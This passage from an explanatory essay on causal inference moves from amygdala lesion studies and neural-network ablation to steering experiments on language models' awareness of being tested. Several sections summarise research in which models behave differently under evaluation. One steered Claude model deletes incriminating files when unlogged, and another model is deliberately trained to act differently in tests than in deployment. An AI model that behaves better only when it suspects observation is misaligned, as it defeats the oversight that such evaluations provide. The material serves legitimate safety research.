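The amygdala is a structure on each side of the brain. Animals with a damaged amygdala typically don't avoid predators. People with damage confined to the amygdala on both sides are extremely rare, and the best known is S.M., a woman with Urbach-Wiethe disease. For *The Human Amygdala and the Induction and Experience of Fear* (2011), Feinstein, Adolphs and colleagues tried to frighten her.

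Researchers took her to a pet shop that sold snakes and spiders, animals she had told them for years that she hated. She held a snake for more than three minutes, rated her fear at no more than 2 out of 10, and asked 15 times whether she could touch one of the larger, more dangerous ones. She led a group of strangers through a haunted house, rated her fear at 0 throughout, and startled one of the actors by poking him in the head. She felt little or no fear while watching ten clips from frightening films, though she remarked that most people would probably find them scary.

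S.M. also completed eight fear questionnaires several times over three years and always scored near the bottom. For three months, she rated her feelings when a handheld computer prompted her at random moments, and she never reported being afraid. She had had good reason to be afraid in the past, since people had held her up at knifepoint and at gunpoint.

Her intelligence, memory and language are normal, and films meant to cause disgust, sadness or happiness did so. Feinstein and colleagues concluded that her deficit is largely specific to fear. The diary supports a slightly weaker conclusion, because her ratings for "guilty" and "ashamed" also stayed at the lowest level, and the researchers did not collect diaries from healthy people for comparison.

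These results suggest that the amygdala is necessary for fear, but the researchers limited their claim to external threats. They argued that S.M.'s damage disconnects the areas that perceive such threats from the brainstem and hypothalamus, which organise the response. A threat from inside the body, such as the pain of a heart attack, might reach the brainstem directly, so they predicted that it could still make her feel fear or panic.

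### Panic without an amygdala

Feinstein, Buzza and colleagues (2013), in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage*, tested this on S.M. and two other women with the same disease. Each took a breath of air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which creates a feeling of suffocation. According to the University of Iowa's *New study contends different areas of brain responsible for external versus internal* (2013), all three panicked. They gasped, their hearts raced, and they tried to tear off their masks. Afterwards they called the sensation "panic" and said it was completely new to them.

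Not all of the team expected this. John Wemmie, the senior author, had found in 2009 that the amygdala of mice can detect carbon dioxide and produce fear, and he had expected the same of humans. The experiment therefore tested two conflicting predictions.

The amygdala is not necessary for every kind of fear, but S.M.'s earlier tests still suggest that it is necessary for fear of external threats. The 2013 experiment also supports this. Before inhaling the gas, many of the healthy participants began to sweat and their heart rates rose. The patients showed no fear at that point but panicked after inhaling it. Neither study tested whether amygdala activity is sufficient for fear, because researchers cannot activate a missing structure.

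All three patients panicked, but only three of the 12 healthy participants did. The University of Iowa account suggests that an intact amygdala may normally inhibit panic, but three patients are weak evidence for this. If the damage made no difference, there would be about a 4% chance that the six people who panicked included all three patients. Two of the patients are also identical twins, so they hardly count as independent cases.

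In *Panic Anxiety in Humans with Bilateral Amygdala Lesions* (2016), Khalsa, Feinstein and colleagues later gave the twins isoproterenol, a drug similar to adrenaline that makes the heart pound. Both felt anxious, but only one panicked, compared with four of 15 healthy women. Every healthy participant felt breathless, but the other twin did not. The twins have the same genes and matching amygdala damage, so a researcher who had tested only one could have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

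### Single cases and double dissociations

S.M. lost one emotion and kept others, a pattern that neuropsychologists call a dissociation. This pattern can occur even if the brain does not handle fear separately. Suppose all emotions draw on one shared capacity, and that fear needs 80% of it and joy only 40%. Damage anywhere that left 60% of the capacity would eliminate fear and spare joy.

On this account, no amount of damage could abolish joy but spare fear. A patient with that pattern would refute the account and, together with S.M., would form a *double dissociation*. The best-known example comes from memory research. After surgeons removed much of his hippocampus in 1953, a man known as H.M. could repeat a string of digits but could not form lasting memories of events. Another patient, K.F., could repeat only one or two digits but had a largely normal long-term memory. So neither ability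 can simply be a more demanding version of the other.

To complete the comparison between the two kinds of fear, researchers would need someone who fears snakes but cannot panic from carbon dioxide. One patient who stayed calm when given carbon dioxide would not be convincing, because nine of the 12 healthy participants stayed calm too.

Single cases have other limits. Nobody assigned the damage at random, and the studies compare S.M. with other people, not with herself before the illness. Her brain has also had decades to reorganise. If other regions take over a damaged region's function, the damage may seem to have no effect even though the region normally contributes. This can't explain why S.M. doesn't fear snakes, since any takeover there evidently failed, but it could help explain why she panicked. The 2013 study shows that three people could panic from carbon dioxide without an amygdala,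 but a healthy amygdala may still contribute to that panic in other people.

### Three ways to ablate a component

Neural networks avoid the problem of reorganisation, because ablating a component doesn't change the network's weights. But the researcher has to replace the component's output with some value, and the result can depend on which value they choose.

In *zero ablation*, the researcher sets the activation to zero. In *mean ablation*, she sets it to its average over many inputs. In *resample ablation*, she replaces it with its value from another input, as in activation patching.

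In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) place all three on one scale. They record the activation on two prompts that differ in the property of interest. The dose is the signed distance of the replacement value from the midpoint of these two activations, divided by half the gap between them. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 replaces the activation with its value on the other prompt.

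Suppose a neuron has the value 8 when the prompt contains the evaluation note and 6 when it doesn't. The midpoint is 7 and half the gap is 1, so the dose is the replacement value minus 7. Suppose also that the note affects refusal only through this neuron, and that the output rises by 2 for each unit of activation. As in the earlier patching example, the output is 3 with the note and −1 without it.

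| Replacement in the prompt with the note | Value | Dose | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | +1 | 3 |
| Resample from another prompt with a note | 7.5 | +0.5 | 2 |
| Resample from the prompt without the note | 6 | −1 | −1 |
| Mean over ordinary text | 5 | −2 | −3 |
| Zero | 0 | −7 | −13 |

The same neuron appears almost irrelevant or overwhelmingly important, depending on the method. Zero ablation removes not only the information about the note but also a contribution of at least 6 that the neuron makes on both prompts and that later layers may rely on. A real network's response would probably not stay linear over so large a change, and the responses Ahmad and colleagues measured levelled off beyond −1.

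The methods can also give different results about whether a component matters at all. If a neuron had the value 8 on every input, zero ablation might ruin the output, while mean and resample ablation would change nothing. The neuron would be necessary for the output but would carry no information about the prompt. Mean ablation can also give later layers a value they never normally receive, such as an average of 5 for a neuron that is always either 0 or 10.

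Whether a part counts as necessary also depends on how the researcher scores the output. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary". On average, the model gave the correct name a logit 3.73 higher than the other name. Munigety used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and found features that responded to particular names. Ablating these features lowered the logit difference by 0.7, so they had a causal effect. But even with 15 of them ablated together, the model still gave the correct name the higher logit on 98% of prompts.

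One reason may be that the 15 features accounted for only 31% of the variation in the activations, so much information about the names could remain elsewhere. The study covers one small model and one task, but it shows that a component can contribute to an answer without being necessary for it.

### Self-repair

Researchers had already found a more puzzling reason why ablations can have little effect on this task. A few attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When researchers ablate them, other heads in later layers begin to supply the name, and the model often still answers correctly. This is called *self-repair*, or the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace those Hercules cut off.

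Because of self-repair, a component can be enough to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it, like either of two switches that can each light the same lamp. Munigety found that copying the output of one name mover into a run with different names was enough to restore the whole difference in the answer. But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers as a group, the score was only 0.14, compared with 0.74 for their backups, so ranking components by removal would have put the backups first.

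Nobody ablates a network's components during ordinary training, so it is not obvious why a network should have such backups. Ahmad and colleagues argue that the later components were already offsetting part of the ablated component's signal, and that they offset less when the signal shrinks. On this account, they are not responding to the damage. Similarly, if income tax is 30%, somebody whose pay falls by £100 loses only £70, because their tax falls by £30 even though the rate stays the same.

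In their equation, the contribution E of a later component depends on the dose λ given to the earlier one:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the later component contributes when the dose λ is zero, and γ is a fixed number. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the unaltered network, where λ is +1, the component contributes −1, so it opposes the right answer. It contributes 0.5 when λ is 0, and 2 when λ is −1. A researcher who saw only the −1 and the 2 might think the component had switched on to repair the damage, although its contribution had followed the same straight line throughout.

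A single ablation can't distinguish a gradual response from an all-or-nothing one, so Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose. They asked four language models to judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They then altered these neurons by different doses and measured the contributions of later components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsehood. Lines fitted to the results at doses of +1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at +½ and −½, depending on the model.

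Of 81 later components, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. On the name task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. The weights alone partly predicted the size of γ. Rescaling, a rival explanation, accounted for at most 4.5% of the response in the components checked. The network rescales the residual stream before reading it, so removing one contribution enlarges the others.

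This is good evidence against a simple switch in most of the components tested, but it doesn't establish that all self-repair works this way. Ahmad and colleagues selected the components by the words they promote or suppress, three of the ten GPT-2 heads did not follow the law, and a smooth curve other than a line could also have fitted the intermediate doses. An earlier study by Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation. One judgement task in four models is not enough to settle the question.

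### Searching for parts that work together

Researchers can avoid misreading self-repair, whatever its cause, by testing components in groups or by blocking the backups. Vaidyanathan and colleagues do both. When they ablate a set of components, they also hold some later ones at their original values, just as Billy's rock was held away from the bottle in the earlier example. With this change, the name movers scored 1.16 and their backups 0.60, which reversed the ranking.

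There are too many sets of components to test them all, so the JuntaLearner method draws random sets and measures the effect of ablating each one. It becomes more likely to draw components that appear in effective sets. It starts with large sets, which can reveal effects that need several components, then shrinks them to find which members matter.

They also check whether an ablation affects other tasks. Removing a component that every task needs would stop the model from naming the right person, even if that component had no specific role in naming. Their "net" score is therefore the damage to the chosen task minus the average damage to four others, such as two-digit addition. On five tasks in three models, JuntaLearner scored higher than methods that use gradients to estimate each component's effect separately, and at least as high as ablating each head individually.

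The net score makes a removal study stronger evidence that a part performs a function, but only relative to the tasks compared. A component that affects only one of the five tasks tested might also affect a sixth.

### Removing transistors from a chip

Researchers rarely know enough about a brain or a language model to check the conclusions of a removal study. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried the methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely. They used a simulation of the 3,510-transistor processor from an early Atari games console and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game would still start.

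Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors on the chip had no effect on the three games, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped one or two games. Some of these disruptions stopped only Donkey Kong and others only Space Invaders, which is a double dissociation. A neuroscientist might conclude that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

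Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading". The transistors implement simple operations, such as adding two digits, that any program can use. Removing one of them might stop only Donkey Kong because, of the three games, only Donkey Kong needs that operation to start. The transistor is necessary for that game under those conditions, but it is not specialised for it, and the result is unlikely to carry over to a fourth game.

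Removing a part can be more informative when the part is larger and more specialised. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a parable from 2014, describes a researcher who studies a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows. The ones that can't display video all have damaged video cards, and she correctly infers that the card is necessary for video, but she still doesn't know how it works. Jonas and Kording similarly accept that removing the console's whole graphics chip might roughly locate a function, but they don't consider that an understanding of the system.

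Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, agree that removal alone can't explain the chip, but they attribute this to the lack of a hypothesis about what the chip was doing. The chip study recorded the first moments of each game with nobody playing. They suggest that an engineer would first study how the characters move, how the score changes and how the screen responds to the joystick, and could then ask which parts of the chip handle each of these. Neuro4ML, an online course, gives the similar example of manipulating the transistors while a player tries to move left and tracing how that input becomes movement on the screen.

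Jonas and Kording concede much of this. They write that they would have learned more from lesions if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation, and that a correct guess about its structure would be fairly easy to test. But they worry that there are so many possible models of the brain that researchers may never guess the right one. Neither group tried the hypothesis-led approach on the chip, so the prediction that it would work there is untested.

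Krakauer and colleagues give an example from biology. In 1948, Lloyd Jeffress proposed how an animal could locate a sound from the difference between its arrival times at the two ears. Signals from the ears would travel along paths with different delays to cells that respond only when both signals arrive together, so the cell that responds would indicate the sound's direction. Researchers were later able to largely confirm this in barn owls because they knew what kind of circuit to look for. Gerbils solve the same problem with a different algorithm. Destroying the relevant cells might leave either animal unable to locate sounds, so that result alone would not show which algorithm the animal had been using.

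## Whether an intervention changes the variable it is named after

A researcher who disables a transistor knows exactly which part she has changed, even if she doesn't know what it does. Many experiments on language models are supposed to tell us more than this. Researchers report that they reduced a model's evaluation awareness and that the model then refused fewer harmful requests. Their argument runs as follows:

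1. The intervention reduced the model's recognition of the test.
2. After the intervention, the model refused less often.
3. Therefore, recognising the test had been causing some of the refusals.

The conclusion also requires that the intervention affected refusal only through recognition. This is the exclusion restriction, applied to a change the researcher made herself. A fat-handed intervention, like the sedative in the ladder example, violates it.

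The first premise, that the intervention changed the model's recognition of being tested, also needs evidence. The researcher calls the numbers she changed "recognition" only because of how she found them. She usually checks this label by counting the model's remarks about being tested or by reading a probe's output, but either measure may reflect a by-product rather than recognition itself.

If the model keeps refusing after an intervention meant to reduce recognition, a researcher may conclude that recognition has no influence on refusal. That conclusion holds only if the intervention reduced recognition enough to matter and did not raise refusal in some other way.

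### How researchers make a steering vector

Most of these experiments add a steering vector to the model's activations. Feng and colleagues made one for QwQ-32B from 16 pairs of short prompts, such as "You are currently being tested:" and "You are currently being deployed:". They ran the model on each prompt and recorded the residual stream at the last token after each of the 64 layers. For each layer, they subtracted the deployment activations from the test activations and averaged the 16 differences to get one vector. To steer the model away from awareness of being tested, they subtracted 0.6 times the vector at six layers, at every token of the prompt and the answer.

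The researchers chose the layers mainly by how well each layer's vector distinguished testing texts from deployment texts. In pilot runs, steering at all 64 layers made the answers incoherent, and so did multiplying the vector by 2.4 instead of 0.6.

Subtracting one prompt's activations from another's gives a vector that contains every difference between the two. A prompt about testing may also make a model more cautious, formal or suspicious, and the vector would then include those differences too.

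Suppose one part of the activations, R, represents recognition of a test and another, C, represents caution. Prompts about testing raise R by 2 and C by 1 on average, so the vector is (2, 1). Remarks about tests depend only on R, and the tendency to refuse equals 2 × C, so recognition has no effect on refusal in this network.

| What the researcher subtracts | Change in remarks | Change in refusal |
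|---|---|---|
| Half of the vector: 1 from R and 0.5 from C | −1 | −1 |
| Only the recognition part: 1 from R | −1 | 0 |
| Only the caution part: 0.5 from C | 0 | −1 |

The ordinary steering vector reduces both remarks and refusal, just as it would if recognition caused refusal. The researcher wanted to run the experiment in the second row, but she can do so only if she knows how to separate R from C.

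### Steering Claude away from recognising tests

Companies that develop language models use steering in their safety assessments. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) describes experiments with 14 vectors. Ten were features from a sparse autoencoder, with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that introduced a fictional scenario and one that introduced a real one.

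The main experiment used 100 invented scenarios in which the model could misbehave, for example by deleting evidence against itself. All the vectors reduced the model's remarks about being tested, but only some increased misbehaviour.

| Test | Answers with remarks, no steering | Misbehaviour, no steering | Misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 invented scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0–9%, depending on the vector |
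| Research sabotage, 50 prompts | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Unrelated vectors of the same length as the feature vectors produced no misbehaviour in the invented scenarios, so the misbehaviour that the feature vectors produced was not simply the result of disturbing the model. However, a vector that combined recognition with ethical restraint would produce the same results. Anthropic cannot definitively rule out this explanation, which it calls uninteresting, but considers it less likely because the prompt pairs don't mention good or bad behaviour and the features don't seem to represent it. The prompts' wording is weak evidence against the explanation, because a vector also contains whatever the model associates with the words.

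In one scenario, the model could delete incriminating files during a maintenance window, when nobody would log the deletion. Without steering, it refused and did not mention a test. When Anthropic subtracted a testing vector, the model deleted the files. Anthropic takes this as suggestive evidence that unstated awareness of being tested contributed to the original refusal. But the steered model didn't reason about the deletion at all, whereas the unsteered model usually does reason about its actions when it misbehaves. Anthropic suggests that steering may have made the model take every action the scenario offered without considering the ethics, or may have degraded its reasoning. Either effect could explain the deletion even if steering did not reduce the model's awareness of being tested.

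Anthropic also checked whether the features matter without steering. It took 1,000 answers from an earlier version of the model, excluded those that mentioned testing, and used the activation of four features to predict which of the rest involved misbehaviour. The predictions were slightly better than chance. We would expect this weak correlation if recognition restrains the model, but it does not show that recognition is the cause.

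Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports similar experiments with four vectors made from prompts. During automated audits, in which another model tries to draw out bad behaviour, one vector reduced remarks and moderately increased misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions. The other three had much smaller effects. In separate tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime, misbehaviour stayed near zero with every vector, even when remarks fell substantially.

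Anthropic measured the remaining recognition with an *activation oracle*, a tool that describes a model's activations in words. On the blackmail test, steering almost eliminated written remarks about being tested, but Anthropic still found signs of awareness in a fairly large share of answers using the oracle. The measure was generous, because it counted any answer with at least one sign among 50 sampled tokens. If the result is taken at face value, however, the model still recognised the test, so the lack of blackmail does not show how it would behave without that recognition.

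Anthropic also raises the possibility that the model detects misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, and that it may do so in deployment too. Suppressing this check would then make the model behave worse than it does with real users. So even if recognising tests does cause refusals, a steered model's behaviour may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in deployment.

The issue persists in later models. Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model makes significantly more remarks about testing than earlier models did, and that its activations largely distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic describes the effects on behaviour as modest so far.

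### A model whose deployment behaviour was known

Nobody knows what Claude would have done had it believed a scenario was real, so there is nothing to compare the steered model with. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026) solved this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and deployment in a way they had chosen.

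The behaviour was writing Python type hints, which are optional notes in code that state what kind of value a variable holds. The researchers first trained the model on documents that said it wrote type hints during evaluation but not in deployment. Other documents said it could recognise a particular cue that always meant it was being tested. They then trained it to use type hints in evaluation settings. After this training, the model wrote more type hints when it appeared to be under evaluation. Steering suppressed this behaviour even when the cue was present.

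This experiment handles the caution problem better than the experiments on Claude. Type hints have no obvious connection with ethics, so we would not expect a vector that reduced caution to remove them. Hua and colleagues built the vector from the original model, before it had learned any link between evaluation and type hints. The simplest explanation is that the extra training connected type hints to the model's existing representation of being tested, and that steering acted on this representation.

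The vector might instead have made the code generally less formal, which would also remove type hints. Steering a model that had never learned the link between tests and type hints would check this. A larger limitation is that the researchers built that link themselves. Their result shows that steering can recover deployment behaviour when a model's behaviour depends on recognising a test. We can't infer from it whether an ordinary model's refusals depend on that recognition, or what else the vector would change in such a model.

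### Two kinds of recognition under one name

The direction of the effect also varies between studies. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, trained probes on passages of reasoning in which models did or did not suspect a test. They then took the 800 rows of the models' weights most aligned with the probe's direction and added that direction to them or subtracted it.

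Steering did not significantly change how often the models carried out requests from two sets of harmful requests. On a third set, which required tools, the results depended on the model and the request. Steering towards awareness made the models carry out more of the requests that involved obviously fictitious websites or data. Steering away from awareness doubled the number of requests with realistic details that one model, Qwen3-32B, carried out.

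One possible reason is that the intervention changed two beliefs. Abdelnabi and Salem distinguish recognising a test of the model from recognising that a scenario is hypothetical. A model that suspects a safety test may refuse to pass it, while a model that thinks a request has no real consequences may comply. The probe was trained to detect only the first kind of recognition, but steering changed both. In QwQ-32B, on the researchers' own prompts, the two changed almost in parallel.

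| Steering | Answers recognising a test | Answers recognising a hypothetical scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Away from awareness | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| None | 17.7% | 32.0% |
| Towards awareness | 57.9% | 71.2% |

If the two beliefs have opposite effects on behaviour, the result of steering will depend on which one has the stronger effect for a particular model and prompt, and the name "test awareness" obscures this.

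### Fixing the neurons behind remarks about testing

Feng and colleagues tried to separate the possible routes in QwQ-32B. They used another language model to find 147 sentences in which QwQ-32B wrote that it might be in a test. For each of the network's 1.8 million neurons, they compared its activation in these sentences with its activation in the rest of the same reasoning texts. They ranked the neurons by the size of this difference and fixed between 1,000 and 30,000 of the top-ranked neurons, each at its average activation in the other sentences. This mean ablation removes the change in these neurons that accompanies a remark about testing.

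The table compares this intervention with the steering vector described earlier, on two sets of harmful requests.

| Requests | Intervention | Answers with remarks | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | None | 14.0% | 31.0% |
| AgentHarm | Steering vector | 11.0% | 23.1% |
| AgentHarm | 10,000 neurons fixed | 1.5% | 22.3% |
| SorryBench | None | 9.2% | 59.4% |
| SorryBench | Steering vector | 3.5% | 51.7% |
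| SorryBench | 20,000 neurons fixed | 0.0% | 50.4% |

On AgentHarm, the two interventions reduced refusals by almost the same amount, although one removed nearly all of the remarks and the other removed few. When Feng and colleagues fixed only 1,000 neurons, remarks fell significantly while refusals stayed close to their original level. We wouldn't expect either result if the interventions affected refusals mainly by reducing the remarks.

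A more direct test used only questions on which the model made no clear remark about testing, either normally or with the selected neurons fixed, so the intervention had no clear remarks to remove. Fixing the 30,000 selected neurons still lowered the refusal rate from 56.5% to 46.4%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons in the same layers lowered it only to 54.5%. So about 2 points of the 10-point fall could come from disturbing that many neurons, and about 8 points depend on which neurons were fixed.

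The 8 points may be a slight overestimate. With random neurons fixed, the model remarked that it might be being tested in 5–9% of cases. The researchers did not exclude those questions, which could have kept refusals a little higher. They also counted only clear suspicions of a test, so some of the other answers may have contained vaguer ones. But the main finding doesn't depend on the comparison with random neurons, and it shows that the intervention can reduce refusals without removing any clear remark.

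### Splitting the fall in refusals

The remaining possibilities are that fixing the neurons weakens recognition that does not appear in the model's output, or that it acts on refusal directly, as the caution part of the vector does in the invented example.

To measure the direct route, Feng and colleagues found a refusal direction at each layer by averaging the activations for prompts that the model nearly always refused and subtracting the average for prompts it nearly always answered. They then fixed the neurons again, but restored the part of the resulting change that lay along the refusal direction. In the invented example, this would be like subtracting from R and leaving C alone.

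With 10,000 neurons fixed, refusal on SorryBench fell from 59.7% to 54.0%. When Feng and colleagues also preserved the refusal component, refusal fell only to 57.3%, so 3.3 of the 5.7 points are due to that component. They divided the other 2.4 points according to whether the model's original answer contained a remark about testing. The table gives each share of the fall, with 95% intervals in brackets.

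| Neurons fixed | Fall in refusals | Answers that had contained remarks | Answers without remarks | Refusal component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.1 points | 10% (−9 to 31) | 39% (−7 to 87) | 51% (0 to 97) |
| 10,000 | 5.7 points | 4% (−6 to 12) | 39% (16 to 62) | 57% (35 to 83) |
| 20,000 | 9.3 points | 5% (−2 to 11) | 47% (32 to 63) | 48% (31 to 64) |

The 4–10% is an upper bound on the effect of losing the remarks, because the intervention also changed the network in other ways that may have reduced refusals in those answers. The 39–47% is an upper bound on the effect of unstated recognition. Those answers had no remarks to lose, so the fall must come from weaker recognition or some other internal change. Both bounds assume that the other changes did not increase refusals. If they did, they would offset part of the effect of awareness, and its true share could be larger than the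 bound.

The 48–57% is an estimate of the refusal component's share of the effect, because the two interventions differ only in that component. The estimate depends on how the researchers defined the component. When they used a single direction for every layer, the share was 35% with 10,000 neurons and 55% with 20,000. If the model also represents refusal along directions they did not find, the 39–47% would include effects through those directions.

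The share for remarks is small partly because only 108 of the 1,320 original answers, about 8%, contained one. With 20,000 neurons fixed and the refusal component preserved, the published figures imply that refusals fell by roughly 6 percentage points among answers that had contained a remark and 5 points among the rest. Losing a remark therefore seems to have had little effect on whether an answer was a refusal. But on a test where most answers contained remarks, the same effect per answer would give remarks a much larger share of the total.

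Another experiment is more compatible with the remarks affecting refusals. Feng and colleagues took the 108 answers, kept the reasoning up to the end of the first remark, and fixed the neurons only from there on. Refusals barely changed. This could mean that a remark, once written, is enough to keep the model refusing. They point out that about 95% of these answers were already refusals, so a small effect of the neurons might not show.

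Only three of the 147 sentences used to select neurons for remarks about testing contained explicit refusal wording. However, the selected neurons were 4.1 to 6.5 times as likely as random neurons to have output weights strongly aligned with the refusal directions, which may explain why they affect refusal. Only 111 of the 30,000 selected neurons were aligned in this way. The finding supports Anthropic's worry about bundled vectors, since it shows in another model that selecting neurons for awareness can also pick up refusal.

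Whether the refusal component is evidence against evaluation awareness as a cause depends on what the neurons represent. If their activity is part of the model's recognition of a test, then recognition causes refusal partly by pushing the activations towards refusal, and the 48–57% is part of awareness's effect. If the neurons have two unrelated functions, the 48–57% is a side effect of a fat-handed intervention. Feng and colleagues conclude that the neurons integrate awareness and refusal, which is compatible with both possibilities. To tell them apart, a researcher could change the model's recognition through the prompt alone and see whether these neurons' contribution to the refusal direction also changes.

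### A variable that can be read but does not steer

Sometimes a direction clearly tracks a variable, but pushing along it does not change the behaviour that the variable should control. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied the realization effect, in which people who gamble tend to take more risk after losing money on paper and less after settling the loss.

The researchers used Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. They took 756 pairs of prompts, one describing an open gain or loss and the other a settled one, and computed a direction from the difference between the two groups' average activations at layer 18. This direction also separated open from settled outcomes in new prompts, including some that a different model had written. The researchers then pushed the activations along it while Gemma chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs.

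The average wager rose by 7 francs with a push towards "settled" and by 12 francs with an equally strong push towards "open". If the direction controlled the wager, one push should have raised it and the other lowered it. The median change was zero at every strength tested.

The correlational evidence alone would have been misleading. Across the prompts, an activation one standard deviation further towards "settled" was associated with a wager 84 francs higher. Controlling for prompt features such as the subject and the amount of money reduced the difference to 5 francs, which was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in activation was almost uncorrelated with the difference in wager (0.07).

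Walsh and Barkett conclude that being able to read a variable from a network is not enough to show that the network relies on it. Their results support this, but they don't establish that the open or settled status of a loss has no influence on Gemma's wagers. In a separate check, they asked the model to classify each outcome as settled or not. Steering raised the share it called settled from 14.0% to 19.8%, and steering in the opposite direction lowered it to 12.0%. The check was rough because it used a slightly different vector and some prompts repeated the instructions. But if steering hardly changed the model's judgement of whether a loss was settled, it may not have changed the variable enough to test its effect on wagers.

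### A patch that works through an unused path

In the opposite error, an intervention controls behaviour through activations that don't normally carry the effect. Makelov and colleagues described one such case in 2023, the *subspace illusion*, which can arise when a researcher patches a direction that combines several activations.

A hypothetical network has three activations, A, B and C, and its output is 2B + C. A and C are both 1 when the prompt contains the evaluation note and 0 when it doesn't, but A has no effect on the output. B is always 0, so C alone produces the model's response to the note, although changing B would also change the output.

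The researcher copies values from the run with the note into the run without it. To patch an equal mixture of A and B, she measures how far the first run's activations lie along the direction in which A and B increase equally. Moving the second run's activations to the same position along that direction adds 0.5 to A and 0.5 to B.

| What she patches | A, B and C afterwards | Output | Normalised score |
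|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Equal mixture of A and B | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1 | 1 |

The mixture restores the whole effect, although neither A nor B carries any of it. A supplies the information about the note, and the patch transfers it to B, which the network never uses for this purpose. This is the dormant parallel pathway that Lin and Liu want researchers to rule out. An automated search for the highest-scoring direction could find the mixture as easily as C.

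One check is to split the direction into a part that can affect later layers and a part that can't, then patch only the first part. Here the first part is B, and patching it alone has no effect, so the mixture's apparent effect depended on an activation that doesn't itself affect later layers.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition is too broad, because some intuitive and desirable explanations would also qualify as illusions. They also attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to that group's methods of training and evaluating patches. The arithmetic above holds whichever side is right. The two groups disagree about how often the problem occurs in real networks, and about whether a direction that fails the check is necessarily a bad explanation.

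### When almost any mechanism fits

The problem gets worse when researchers can look for a variable in any pattern of activations, not only along a straight line. In 2025, Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly general assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. They obtained perfect scores even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

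Suppose a layer has one activation, which takes the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four prompts, and the model refuses whenever the value is below 2.5. A researcher proposes a more elaborate mechanism, in which the model computes whether the prompt is long and whether it mentions a person, and refuses if both are true or both are false.

| Activation | Long prompt? | Mentions a person? | Model's response |
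|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Refuses |
| 2 | No | No | Refuses |
| 3 | Yes | No | Complies |
| 4 | No | Yes | Complies |

She tests the claim by intervention. She wants to change the answer for "long" to "no" in the first prompt and leave the other answer alone, so she looks up the row for "no" and "yes" and sets the activation to 4. The model responds as she predicted. Every other intervention of this kind will succeed too, because each combination of answers has its own row, and the activation in every row produces the right response. But the network only compares one number with 2.5, so her table performs the computation that she attributes to the model.

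In this case, testing new prompts might expose the mistake, since the table has no entries for them. But a flexible enough mapping can avoid that failure by computing the new prompts' properties. Researchers therefore have to limit what the mapping can do, and they should try it on a network with random weights to check that the limit is strict enough. Steering vectors and most probes are strictly limited because they allow only a single direction. If the network doesn't represent the variable along a single direction, though, researchers may miss it even when the network uses it.

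## Negative controls

A *negative control* is a comparison in which the claimed cause cannot act. One example is a network with random weights, which cannot do the task. If a researcher finds an algorithm for the task in that network, her method must be faulty. A *positive control* is a comparison in which she already knows there is an effect, so a test that fails to find it is faulty.

In the naloxone experiments, the volunteers whose placebo relief followed ketorolac, a non-opioid painkiller, served as a negative control, because naloxone could not reverse their relief by blocking opioids.

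### Control exposures and control outcomes

Laboratory scientists have long used negative controls, such as leaving out the ingredient they think is active. Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen showed in *Negative Controls* (2010) how to use them in observational studies, where the main worry is confounding. A *negative control exposure* takes the place of the cause. The same confounders link it to the outcome, but it cannot produce the outcome by the claimed mechanism. A *negative control outcome* takes the place of the outcome. The same confounders link it to the cause, but the cause cannot affect it.

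Older people who have had the flu vaccine die less often in winter, but they may also have been healthier to begin with. In 2006, Jackson and colleagues found that vaccinated people also died less often before the flu season started, when the vaccine had nothing to protect them from. The difference in these earlier deaths, a negative control outcome, showed that the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups were not comparable.

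A negative control is informative only if it shares the suspected bias but not the claimed mechanism. In the earlier ladder example with an unmeasured confounder, bad sleep raised both fear and reluctance to climb. Fear had no effect on reluctance, but the regression estimated its effect at 0.5. The researcher could also measure people's reluctance to do a task that fear of a ladder can't influence, and run the same regression.

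| Control task | Effect of bad sleep on reluctance to do it | Apparent effect of fear on reluctance to do it | Apparent effect on climbing minus this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a long form | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
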